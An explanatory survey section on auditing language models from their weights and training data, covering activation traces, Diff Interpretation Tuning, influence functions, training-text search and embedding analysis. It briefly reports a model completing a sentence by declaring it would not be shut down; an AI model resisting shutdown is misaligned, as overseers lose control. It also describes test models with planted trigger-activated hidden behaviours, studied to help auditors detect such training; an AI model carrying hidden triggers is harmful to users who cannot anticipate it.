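Tuning on a narrow subject can leave a clear trace in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran random text, unrelated to the tuning, through a model before and after tuning and took the difference between the activations at the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the tuning data in format and general content. This intervention shows that the trace can cause the behaviour.

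Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data largely removed the trace. Minder and colleagues suspect the trace reflects overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too specifically. Many test models with planted behaviours are made with this kind of narrow tuning, so methods that work on them may do worse on commercial models, which developers tune on a wide mixture of data.

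### Turning a weight difference into words

Goel and colleagues try to describe what a model has learned, which neither a list of changed weights nor a shifted activation does. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains a LoRA adapter to make a tuned model describe its own changes.

They first made 4,760 tuned versions of the same model, each with a rank-1 LoRA update and a hidden interest in a different topic. The interest appeared only if the user's message began with a code that had the right first three digits. One version mentioned basketball after the code 432123 but answered normally after 123456. The researchers then trained a single rank-16 adapter A to minimise

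$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(M_i \oplus A,\; q_i,\; y_i)$$

Here Mᵢ is a tuned model, ⊕ means adding the adapter to it, qᵢ is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct answer. The loss measures how poorly the combined model predicts that answer. The adapter was trained on 4,660 of the models and tested on the other 100.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the tuned models directly without it and 1.38 for guessing the topic from 20 ordinary conversations. The adapter did about as well as a method given 20 conversations that included the secret code. It also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, which was absent from its training.

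A second experiment used models tuned on 100 invented news stories about the same event. A separate adapter had to produce the headline that summed up the stories, which is easier than recovering the stories. Its average score was 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

These scores are good evidence that the tuned weights contain readable information about the topic, because the researchers planted the topics and knew the answers. But an adapter's answer is still a prediction and doesn't show which weights are responsible for a behaviour. Goel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the adapter mainly reads the weight changes or the activations they produce.

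Training the adapter requires the original model, since all the practice models have to come from it. Once trained, the adapter works without access to the original, but only on tuned models descended from it. Developers often don't say which model theirs was built from, so even choosing the right adapter could be difficult.

The method also doesn't transfer between kinds of change. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data and expect more variety to help. Transfer between tuning methods was better. An adapter trained only on rank-1 updates still worked on LoRA updates of higher rank. It also did well on full fine-tuning of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B.

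Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LoRAs*, train networks that take LoRA weights as input. A LoRA file already contains the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so there is no need to subtract one from the other. As with an attention head's value and output matrices, scaling B up and A down by the same factor doesn't change their product, and the networks account for this symmetry. Any link that such a network finds between the weights and a property would again be only a correlation until someone tested it by changing the update.

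DIT failed most clearly at identifying the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters got none of the 100 test codes right for any of the five models tried, as would be expected from random guessing. The researchers suggest that the code is harder to find because an adapter can reveal a topic by setting off the hidden behaviour, but to find the code it has to work backwards through whatever the model uses to recognise it.

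## How do researchers trace a behaviour to training data?

A weight difference combines the effects of every example a model trained on, so researchers can't tell from it which examples produced a particular behaviour. When the training data is public, they can look for those examples by changing the data and retraining the model, estimating mathematically what retraining would do, or searching the data for text that matches the model's output. Only retraining demonstrates a cause directly, but it takes by far the most computation.

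### Models with public training data

Most popular open models aren't suitable for tracing a behaviour to training data, because their developers publish the weights without the data. An early exception was Pythia, a suite of models in several sizes that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023. *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia's checkpoints start at step 0 and continue every 1,000 steps to step 143,000, with extra ones near the beginning. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues added copies of the smaller models trained with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so comparing these copies shows how much models can differ by chance alone.

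The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its first OLMo model in 2024. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show which data was used at each training step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's current release, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published all their intermediate checkpoints, training data, code and logs, including those for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It also published the 9-trillion-token pool from which it drew about 6 trillion tokens for pretraining, so other researchers can test a different selection. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists a similar release for six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, including 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and logs from 58 training runs.

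These releases document how each model was made, but a controlled comparison also needs a second model that differs in only one respect. DataDecide, another Ai2 project, provides such comparisons for small models trained on 25 different datasets. Training a second large model is usually too expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors to train and evaluate Olmo 3 Think 32B, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Repeating the process with one document removed would cost the same again.

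### Changing one thing and training again

In a controlled experiment, researchers train two models with the same design, budget and seed, changing only one choice. If the models then behave differently, the cause must be that choice or something that necessarily changes with it.

In *How Training Window Length Shapes Neural Language Model Weights*, Bugaud varied the context window, the amount of text a model processes at once during training. Bugaud trained a transformer with 81 million parameters, and a GRU and a RetNet with about 40 million each, at ten window lengths from 128 to 65,536 tokens. Each run used 500 million tokens in total. In runs with equal numbers of steps, each doubling of the window from 2,048 tokens upwards rotated the final weights by about 31.5°, a cosine similarity of 0.85.

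Two transformers trained from different random seeds gave almost the same angle, but their weights moved in perpendicular directions. So even if an inspector knew how a longer window changes one model's weights, they couldn't look for the same change in a model that started from different random weights.

Within one seed, the changes from consecutive doublings pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.45. Bugaud attributes most of this to the arithmetic, because both changes are calculated using the model in the middle. If the weights of three models varied independently around the same point, the two changes would have a similarity of about −0.5 on average.

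The KL divergence between the models' predictions was 0.27 for neighbouring windows and 0.31 for different seeds. Doubling the window therefore mattered slightly less than changing the seed, so a comparison based on one seed can mislead. Weights trained on short windows failed badly on long ones, but 100 steps of further training closed the gap. Even this experiment can't isolate the window completely, because with a fixed number of tokens per step, doubling the window halves the number of separate passages in each step.

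#### Narrow data and weight spectra

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used controlled training to study data that developers choose because it resembles benchmark tests. They suspected that such data raises test scores without improving a model's wider abilities. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion tokens under four conditions.

The baseline used varied data throughout. A second run used the same data but kept the learning rate high. The other two used narrower data for the first half of training, then switched to the baseline data. For one, Zou and colleagues kept a random 10% of the early texts and repeated each ten times. For the other, they had a Qwen3 model rewrite the early texts with more common words and more standard structures.

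They then calculated the tail exponent of each weight matrix. The table shows the share of matrices with an exponent between 2 and 6, a range they associate with healthy training. The narrow data ended at about step 36,000.

| Training run | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 72,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied data | 81.7% | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| Varied data, high learning rate | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.2% |
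| Repeated texts, then varied data | 79.9% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Simplified texts, then varied data | 77.2% | 78.1% | 77.2% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a model largely recovers from repetition, while simplified text has a lasting effect. That effect is very small on this measure. The percentages fit a total of 224 matrices, seven in each of the model's 32 layers, so the simplified run finished only three matrices behind the baseline. A different seed might produce a gap that size. The high learning rate, by comparison, made a difference of 39 matrices. The value matrices in the deeper layers are somewhat better evidence of a lasting effect, because their exponents stayed higher after simplified text than in the baseline.

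The main text gives no test scores for these four runs, so they show an effect on spectra but don't establish one on generalisation. In another experiment in the paper, which does include scores, Zou and colleagues removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text. The share of matrices in the healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, but test scores improved in four of five categories, so an inspector judging by the spectrum alone would have preferred the worse data.

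Zou and colleagues also compared released models built from Qwen3-4B-Base. This evidence is only correlational, because the models' developers made many different choices. The value matrices of AndesVL differ from the base model's by about 20%, while those in layers 2 to 20 of Qwen3-VL differ by 140–150% and have almost no correlation with the base model's. On MathVision, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, AndesVL scored 27.1 and Qwen3-VL scored 51.6. The researchers see a link between deeper changes to the weights and broader ability. But a third model, InternVL3.5, changed about as little as AndesVL and scored 54.4, so the size of the change can't explain the difference on this test.

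### How influence functions work

Measuring each training example's effect by retraining would take one run per example. Influence functions instead estimate these effects from a single trained model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the method to Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics. Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

The method asks what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training:

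$$\text{influence} = -\nabla f^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L$$

Here f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. Its gradient, ∇f, gives how fast f changes as each parameter increases. L is the model's loss, or prediction error, on the training example, and ∇L is its gradient. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data, or how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change.

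The derivation of the formula starts at the lowest point of the training loss, where the slope is zero. Giving the example a small extra weight ε adds a slope of ε∇L. The parameters then shift by δ until the curvature cancels the new slope, so Hδ + ε∇L = 0 and δ = −εH⁻¹∇L. Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the change in behaviour.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with

$$\nabla f = (1,2), \qquad \nabla L = (-4,-1), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

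Raising either parameter would reduce the loss on this example, so giving the example more weight pulls both upwards. The pull on the first parameter is 4 and the curvature there is 2, so it moves at a rate of 4/2 = 2. The second moves at a rate of 1. Since f rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second, the influence is 1×2 + 2×1 = +4.

This is a rate, so an extra weight of 0.001 would raise f by about 0.004. Removing the example from a set of 1,000 is like changing its weight by −0.001, which would lower f by about 0.004. Some researchers instead calculate the effect of removing the example, which reverses the sign, and many use a loss for f, so a lower value means better performance.

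#### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually don't meet this assumption. Developers rarely train a model until it converges, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse.

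The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a constant to the curvature. In the example above, adding 1 changes the curvatures from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, and the influence falls from 4 to about 2.3. The answer depends partly on the researcher's choice of constant. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that such fixes also change what the formula estimates. It then estimates how the finished model would respond to a small change, which can differ from the effect of training without the example from the start.

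Removing one example at a time can also miss overlapping causes. If two documents contain the same fact, removing only one may have no effect, even though removing both would leave the model unable to reproduce the fact.

#### Approximations for large models

H has a row and a column for every parameter. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would have about 64 quintillion entries, making it far too large to store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways to avoid this problem.

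GradSim ignores curvature, which gives the example above an influence of 6 instead of 4. This can change how examples rank. A second example with ∇L = (0, −2.5) has an influence of 5 with or without the curvature correction, so it ranks above the first example when curvature is included and below it otherwise.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two smaller matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it stores about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC but takes more computation. TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. Researchers often reduce computation further by scoring only a sample of the data, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with about 5 million sentences.

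Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest application so far. Ruis and colleagues later applied it to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of the cases Ruis and colleagues studied. It is hard to tell whether those rankings were wrong or the models had learned the facts from other documents, because retraining models of this size to find out would be extremely expensive.

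### Do the estimates match actual retraining?

Researchers have checked the estimates on small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used five models with about 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, it tested whether the models preferred a correct sentence to an almost identical incorrect one. One pair differed only in whether "most adults" noticed "themselves" or "herself".

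In one study, researchers used influence functions to rank the training sentences and excluded those that contained the phenomenon itself. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data, then retrained each model with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own influential sentences were removed, but by only 0.3 points when another phenomenon's were.

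This is strong causal evidence that the rankings are informative, especially since Dai and colleagues ranked the sentences with one set of test pairs and measured accuracy on another. But the evidence is about groups of 60,000 sentences, so it doesn't show that any particular sentence mattered. Some of the largest drops in accuracy were also for phenomena that the original models had barely learned, where a small change could reverse many answers.

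#### Finding sentences already known to matter

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the test in reverse. They removed every training sentence their filters flagged as containing a certain construction or fact, then trained one model on the full data and another on the rest. They kept the questions that only the first model answered correctly, since the removed sentences had made the difference there, and checked whether influence functions would find the removed sentences.

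For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the same construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the influence methods reached at most 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 100%. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and GradSim was the weakest.

A ranking can score low here and still be right. Many of the other sentences were related to the construction, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself", and the experiment by Dai and colleagues shows that such indirect evidence can matter.

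Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. In a breakdown of the K-FAC results, 66% contained only one. Some high-ranking sentences were short fragments, such as a place and a date at the top of a news report. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their method of normalising the scores, which gives more weight to each name in a short text.

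The Wikipedia model knew 20.5% of 3,221 facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences behind the facts it had learned and retrained it. The retrained model knew 17.3%. It had lost 261 facts, which implies that it had also gained about 160. They suggest that it gained facts because the removals eliminated competing answers. Without Warsaw in the data, for example, a model is less likely to choose it when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. A controlled experiment measures the effect of everything removed, including side effects like this.

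#### Predicting individual answers

The estimates are much weaker for individual answers. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. It scored how well each method predicted the effects of different subsets of the pretraining data on 500 test texts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For the model with 897 million parameters, the paper's own method, STRIDE, scored 0.16, compared with 0.11 for LoGRA, an influence method, and 0.09 for simple keyword matching. STRIDE learns how training on a subset of the data shifts the model's outputs, then works out which examples would account for the shifts. All the scores for pretraining were between about 0.07 and 0.18.

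This is compatible with the large effects that Dai and colleagues found, because they removed only the most influential sentences and averaged over many test pairs. A random subset has a small effect on any one text, which noise can easily hide.

Dagli and colleagues also applied STRIDE to larger models without checking the results by retraining. OLMo-2-7B completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down by declaring that it would not be shut down. STRIDE traced this to advice for US government contractors during a federal shutdown. That document may have had some effect on the completion, but it could just as plausibly have scored highly because of the shared word "shutdown".

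### Searching the training text

Text search is much faster because it doesn't use the weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with the model's full training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data is 3.2 billion documents totalling 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes 4.5 seconds on average to process an answer of about 450 tokens.

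The tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passage starting at each token of the answer that appears word for word in the data. It discards passages that cross a sentence boundary or sit inside longer matches, then keeps the most distinctive of the rest, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.

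The tool measures how distinctive a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, with a lower product meaning more distinctive. A passage of three tokens that each make up one in 100 tokens of the data has a product of one in a million. A passage of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 has a product of one in 10 billion, so it ranks higher despite being shorter. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

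A match proves that the words were in the training data, which can help a reader check a claim. For example, Liu and colleagues traced a statement about Seattle's Space Needle to a web page. The match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that page, and Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting matches as causes.

In one example, a model solved a competition maths problem, and one line of its working, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in its tuning data. It is hard to tell whether the model memorised the line or learned the formula from thousands of other problems and produced the line independently. Training without the matching document could help to separate these explanations, although other copies might hide its effect.

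Dagli and colleagues showed that the distinction matters in practice. They planted copies of mathematics test problems in web text, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on it, then searched for the copies with a tool that measures text similarity. The tool found the copies for 90% of the problems the model had memorised and 94% of those it hadn't, so a match was no more likely when the model had memorised the problem. LoGRA, which does use the model's weights, found 62% of the copies, compared with about 1% by chance.

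Tracing can also miss the true source if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts an exact match, leaving short fragments that appear in many documents. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source first.

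### Weights keep drifting after behaviour settles

Saved checkpoints also let researchers compare how quickly a model's weights and behaviour change. Kishino and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They left out one checkpoint, from step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model, because its weights were anomalous.

They measured behaviour with a method from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025). Each model calculates the log-probability of each of the same 10,000 texts, producing a list of 10,000 numbers. Once the lists are adjusted for averages, the squared distance between two of them approximates the KL divergence between the models.

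For both weights and behaviour, the squared distance from a starting checkpoint grew roughly as a power of the number of steps since then:

$$\text{squared distance} \propto (\text{steps})^{c}$$

Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponent c was about 1 for the weights and about 0.2 for behaviour. This means that over ten times as many steps, the squared distance grew about tenfold for the weights but only 1.6-fold for behaviour. An exponent of 1 is typical of a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction. The model's predictions stayed close to what they were even as its weights kept moving away from their earlier values.

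The 410-million-parameter model's behaviour was still changing at step 100,000, but more slowly than at step 10,000. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.069 bits per byte of text at step 10,000 and by 0.023 at step 100,000. By comparison, models trained with different seeds differed by about 0.11, and the median difference between 66 fine-tuned models and their base models was 0.40. These figures are averages over ordinary text, so a change that affected only a few unusual prompts would barely alter them.

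Kishino and colleagues suggest that the weights can move through a flat region of the loss, where many settings work about equally well. The training objective limits how far predictions can drift, but it does little to restrict changes to the weights that leave predictions the same.

A large distance between the weights of two checkpoints is weak evidence of a change in behaviour unless it exceeds the drift expected from ordinary training. A small distance can also accompany a large change in behaviour, since zeroing two weights was enough to ruin OLMo-1B.

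## What do released weights reveal about undisclosed training data?

Outsiders can't search the training data of most popular open models, because it is private. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines how much developers disclose about pretraining, and its criteria cover what outsiders lack: the amount of data, its languages and subjects, and enough detail to rebuild it. Researchers have tried to recover some of this information from the models themselves. They have made the most progress with fine-tuning data, because the datasets are small and the weights from before and after fine-tuning are often both public.

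### Finding documents with the same effect

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for public documents that would change a base model in the same way as its undisclosed tuning data did. Their method, SELECT, has five steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the weight difference.
2. Collect a pool of public text. If the tuned model is a classifier, use it to label every document, since the real labels are unknown.
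3. For each document, calculate which way training on it would push the weights. To save computation, SELECT does this only for the last layer and compresses each result to 4,096 numbers. It repeats the calculation at several points on a straight line between the two models, because the push changes as training goes on.
4. Choose documents one at a time so that their combined push points along the weight difference.
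5. Train a new copy of the base model on the chosen documents and test it.

The pushes come from the same gradients that influence functions use, but the documents need not have been in the training data.

Considering the documents' combined push helps avoid selecting near-duplicates. Suppose the weight difference points along [1,1], and three documents push the weights by [3,0], [2.9,0] and [0,2]. The first two score highest individually, but their combined push of [5.9,0] has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the weight difference. The first and third together push by [3,2], which has a similarity of 0.98.

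The formula printed in the paper doesn't capture this, because it adds up each document's separate score, which would always favour the first two. But SELECT did much better in the experiments than picking the documents with the highest individual scores, so the program presumably compares directions in some way.

| Test | Random documents | SELECT | Real tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 news topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
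| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative review (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In the three classification tests, the tuned model was GPT-2 medium, trained on 10,000 real examples. SELECT picked 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 from Wikipedia. The tuned model also labelled the random documents, and a new model trained on those labels reached 65.6% on AG News. Choosing documents by their gradients added 14 points. Some of SELECT's success therefore comes from the model's outputs, not its weights.

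The Llama results are harder to interpret. According to the abstract, the models were tuned on MSMARCO, a collection of web documents, but according to the results section, they were tuned on Wikipedia and MSMARCO was the pool. A much simpler method, picking the most predictable texts, also did almost as well as SELECT on the smaller model, with a perplexity of 2.63 compared with 2.61.

SELECT finds useful substitutes for the original documents rather than the documents themselves. A Wikipedia passage about a football club can teach a model to recognise sports news without resembling any article in its tuning data. Morris and colleagues measured how far the chosen texts were from the real ones in meaning. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random documents, 1.07 for SELECT's documents and 0.685 when real tuning examples were used instead. In the Llama tests, SELECT's documents were hardly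 any closer than random ones.

They also mixed the real tuning data into the pool. Results improved as its share rose, which suggests that SELECT might help locate leaked tuning data. But a random choice from the pool would also contain more real examples as that share rose, and the test measured accuracy and distance, not how many real examples SELECT picked.

The pool must also be suitable. When it consisted of film reviews, accuracy on AG News was only 36%. By contrast, guessing the wrong optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, did little harm.

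### Estimating the mix and the amount

An inspector might be able to work out what kinds of text a developer used, and in what proportions, without having any of the original documents. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions for fine-tuned models. It takes sample texts from each candidate category and measures how strongly training on them would push the base model towards the tuned one. Like SELECT, it does this at several points between the two models. A small network, trained on other models whose data proportions are known, then converts the measurements into percentages.

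WARP was tested on BERT and GPT-2, two older and fairly small language models, using four datasets with three to ten categories each. Its estimates of each category's share of the training data were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Assuming equal shares gave an average error of 15.4 points for both models. The best alternative was to add up the results of membership inference, which uses how well the model predicts a text to infer whether that text was in the training data. This gave average errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2.

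Some of WARP's results were weaker than the averages suggest. For GPT-2, membership inference beat WARP on two of the four datasets. On the dataset with ten categories, WARP's error was 6.4 points, barely better than the 6.9 from assuming equal shares. Huang and colleagues also report that WARP cut the strongest alternative's error by 35% and 30%, but the figures in their table work out to 27% and 26%. They haven't tested WARP on large models, and it requires a list of the possible categories and samples from each.

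The number of training examples can also affect the weights measurably. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) examines versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that were tuned with LoRA on between one and 1,000 pictures. With the other settings fixed, smaller datasets produced larger weight updates, probably because the models overfitted to the few images.

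The DSiRe method calculates the singular values of each layer's update and finds the most similar layer in a set of reference models whose dataset sizes are known. Its estimate is the most common dataset size among these matches.

| Possible dataset sizes | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 images | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images | 86% | 1.48 images |
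| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images | 92% | 41.77 images |

These tests are multiple choice, which makes them easier than estimating an unknown number of images. None of the options would be correct for a model tuned on 37 images. The reference models must also be trained with settings similar to those of the model being tested. When Salama and colleagues added mirror images of the training pictures, a common way to enlarge a small dataset, accuracy in the middle range fell from 86% to 60%.

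They didn't test language models, and they left estimating the size of pretraining datasets to future work. A language model's LoRA update could also be large because its developer trained for longer or used a higher learning rate, so the size of the update alone would be weak evidence of the amount of data.

### Tokens that rarely appeared in training

The embedding gives more direct evidence about pretraining because each row belongs to a known token. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text. The most common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so strings that are common in the tokenizer's data become tokens even if they are rare in the model's training data.

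Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, search for such tokens in 24 open models. The title refers to SolidGoldMagikarp, a token known for making some models behave strangely. In a model with separate embedding and output matrices, the training text changes a token's embedding row only when that token appears in the input. Otherwise, the row can change only through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks a row by 0.003%, about 5% of its length remains after 100,000 steps. A very short row therefore suggests that the token was rare or absent in the training text.

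Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. As such a model learns not to predict unused tokens, their rows all move in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused and look for other rows with a high cosine similarity to that average.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. If the model never gave a token a probability of at least 1%, they counted it as confirmed as under-trained. They also checked the method against real token counts for OLMo, whose training data is public. Embedding row lengths closely tracked how often the tokens appeared, from the rarest to the most common. Testing the top 2% found 175 under-trained tokens, and testing nearly the whole vocabulary found only 16 more.

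| Model | Source of tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Models that borrowed a tokenizer tended to have more under-trained tokens, as we would expect if their training data differed from the data used to train the tokenizer. But a token can also be under-trained when its text appears often in the training data. GPT-2's vocabulary includes both "TheNitromeFan", a username, and the fragment "TheNitrome". Whenever the full name appears, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the fragment can stay untrained however often the name appears.

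The test also depends on how the developer applied weight decay, and many developers don't document this. The first version of OLMo didn't apply it to embeddings, so one couldn't identify its unused tokens by looking for short rows.

Researchers can occasionally trace a token to a specific document. StarCoder2, a coding model, has several long tokens made of run-together Latin placeholder text, which Land and Bartolo traced to one document demonstrating long variable names in Java. They also traced some Swiss German tokens to a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. They could do this only because the developers had published the tokenizer's training data. The tokens don't show that the model itself was trained on those documents.

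### What the gpt-oss embeddings suggest

OpenAI's model card for its open gpt-oss models gives few details about the training data other than that it is text-only and contains trillions of tokens. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, looked for more details in the embedding, which covers a vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens.

About 936 tokens had very short rows. Nearly all were reserved tokens or bytes that rarely or never occur in valid text, so their absence from training reveals little about which documents OpenAI chose.

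Among English tokens, the longest rows included those for "code", "logic" and "accordingly". Finke suggests that the last stage of training may have been reinforcement learning on code, or that words used in reasoning receive unusually large updates. Among tokens in other scripts, many of the longest rows were for phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

A long row doesn't show that a phrase was in the training data, so he also asked gpt-oss and GPT-5, which share most of their vocabulary, to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens. Some were translated correctly by every model he tried. A model receives each token as a single unit, without its individual characters, so it could hardly translate a token correctly unless that token had appeared in training.

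This makes it likely that at least some of the phrases were in OpenAI's training data, which is all the post claims with confidence. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the websites themselves, since the same phrases appear in spam on GitHub and in blocklists for content filters. Phrases with more search results on GitHub were more likely to be translated correctly, with a correlation of about 0.45. Finke calls this weak evidence that GitHub was a source, because those phrases may be more common everywhere.

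He also takes failed translations as a sign that a phrase was probably absent from the training data. This is less convincing because, as he points out, weight decay should have shrunk the rows of unused tokens, yet these rows are among the longest. A phrase might also appear many times in spam lists without enough context for a model to learn its meaning.

One commenter objected that the length of a row reflects many factors besides frequency, and that the argument about unused tokens assumes a particular kind of weight decay. This objection matters most for the guesses about reinforcement learning, which rest on the lengths alone, and doesn't affect the translation test. For GPT-5, whose weights are private, the evidence came from the model's answers, and the embedding only helped to choose which tokens to ask about.

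### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Two studies from 2026 look for traces of a whole pretraining mix. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues trained GPT-2 models in three sizes, from 51 million to 355 million parameters. For each size, they trained one model for 85% of the planned steps, then made 100 copies and finished training each on its own mix of web text, books, mathematics, code and French.

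In each set, 20 copies finished their training on a single kind of text, four per kind. Among these copies, the kind of text explained more than 85% of the variation in the weights. The weights changed in similar directions in copies trained on the same mix, and in nearly perpendicular directions in copies trained on different mixes.

They also trained a generator to produce complete weights for a requested mix of training data. For mixes it had not been trained on, the generated models' perplexity differed from that of real models by 4.1–5.1% on average. Using the existing model with the closest mix gave a difference of 5.8–6.0%. So the link between data and weights is regular enough to predict one from the other, although using the model with the closest mix is almost as accurate.

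An inspector would need to work in the opposite direction, from weights to data. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, trained a network to do this for small language models. The network gives the same answer regardless of the order of a model's neurons or attention heads. Its predictions of the training mix were closer to the truth than those of earlier networks of this kind, with a 25% lower KL divergence. The paper describes the task as a small-scale stand-in for auditing real models.

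Nobody appears to have recovered the pretraining mix of a popular open model this way. The clear pattern Biggs and colleagues found depends partly on all the copies sharing most of their training. Bugaud's results for different random seeds suggest that the pattern might not hold between models that started from different weights. An inspector could avoid this problem by using a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, but most developers who publish those checkpoints also publish their data.

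### Topic, quantity or document?

Evidence from the tokenizer, the weights and the model's outputs can support different claims about the training data.

| Evidence | Topic or phrase | Approximate quantity | Specific document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Shows what was in the tokenizer's data | Rough order of frequency in that data | Only if that data is public |
| Weights | Good for narrow fine-tuning, limited for pretraining | Works in small tests with known options | Finds substitutes |
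| Outputs | Good for narrow fine-tuning, some phrases from pretraining | Rough estimates from many separate judgements | Some text from narrow fine-tuning, mostly weak for pretraining |

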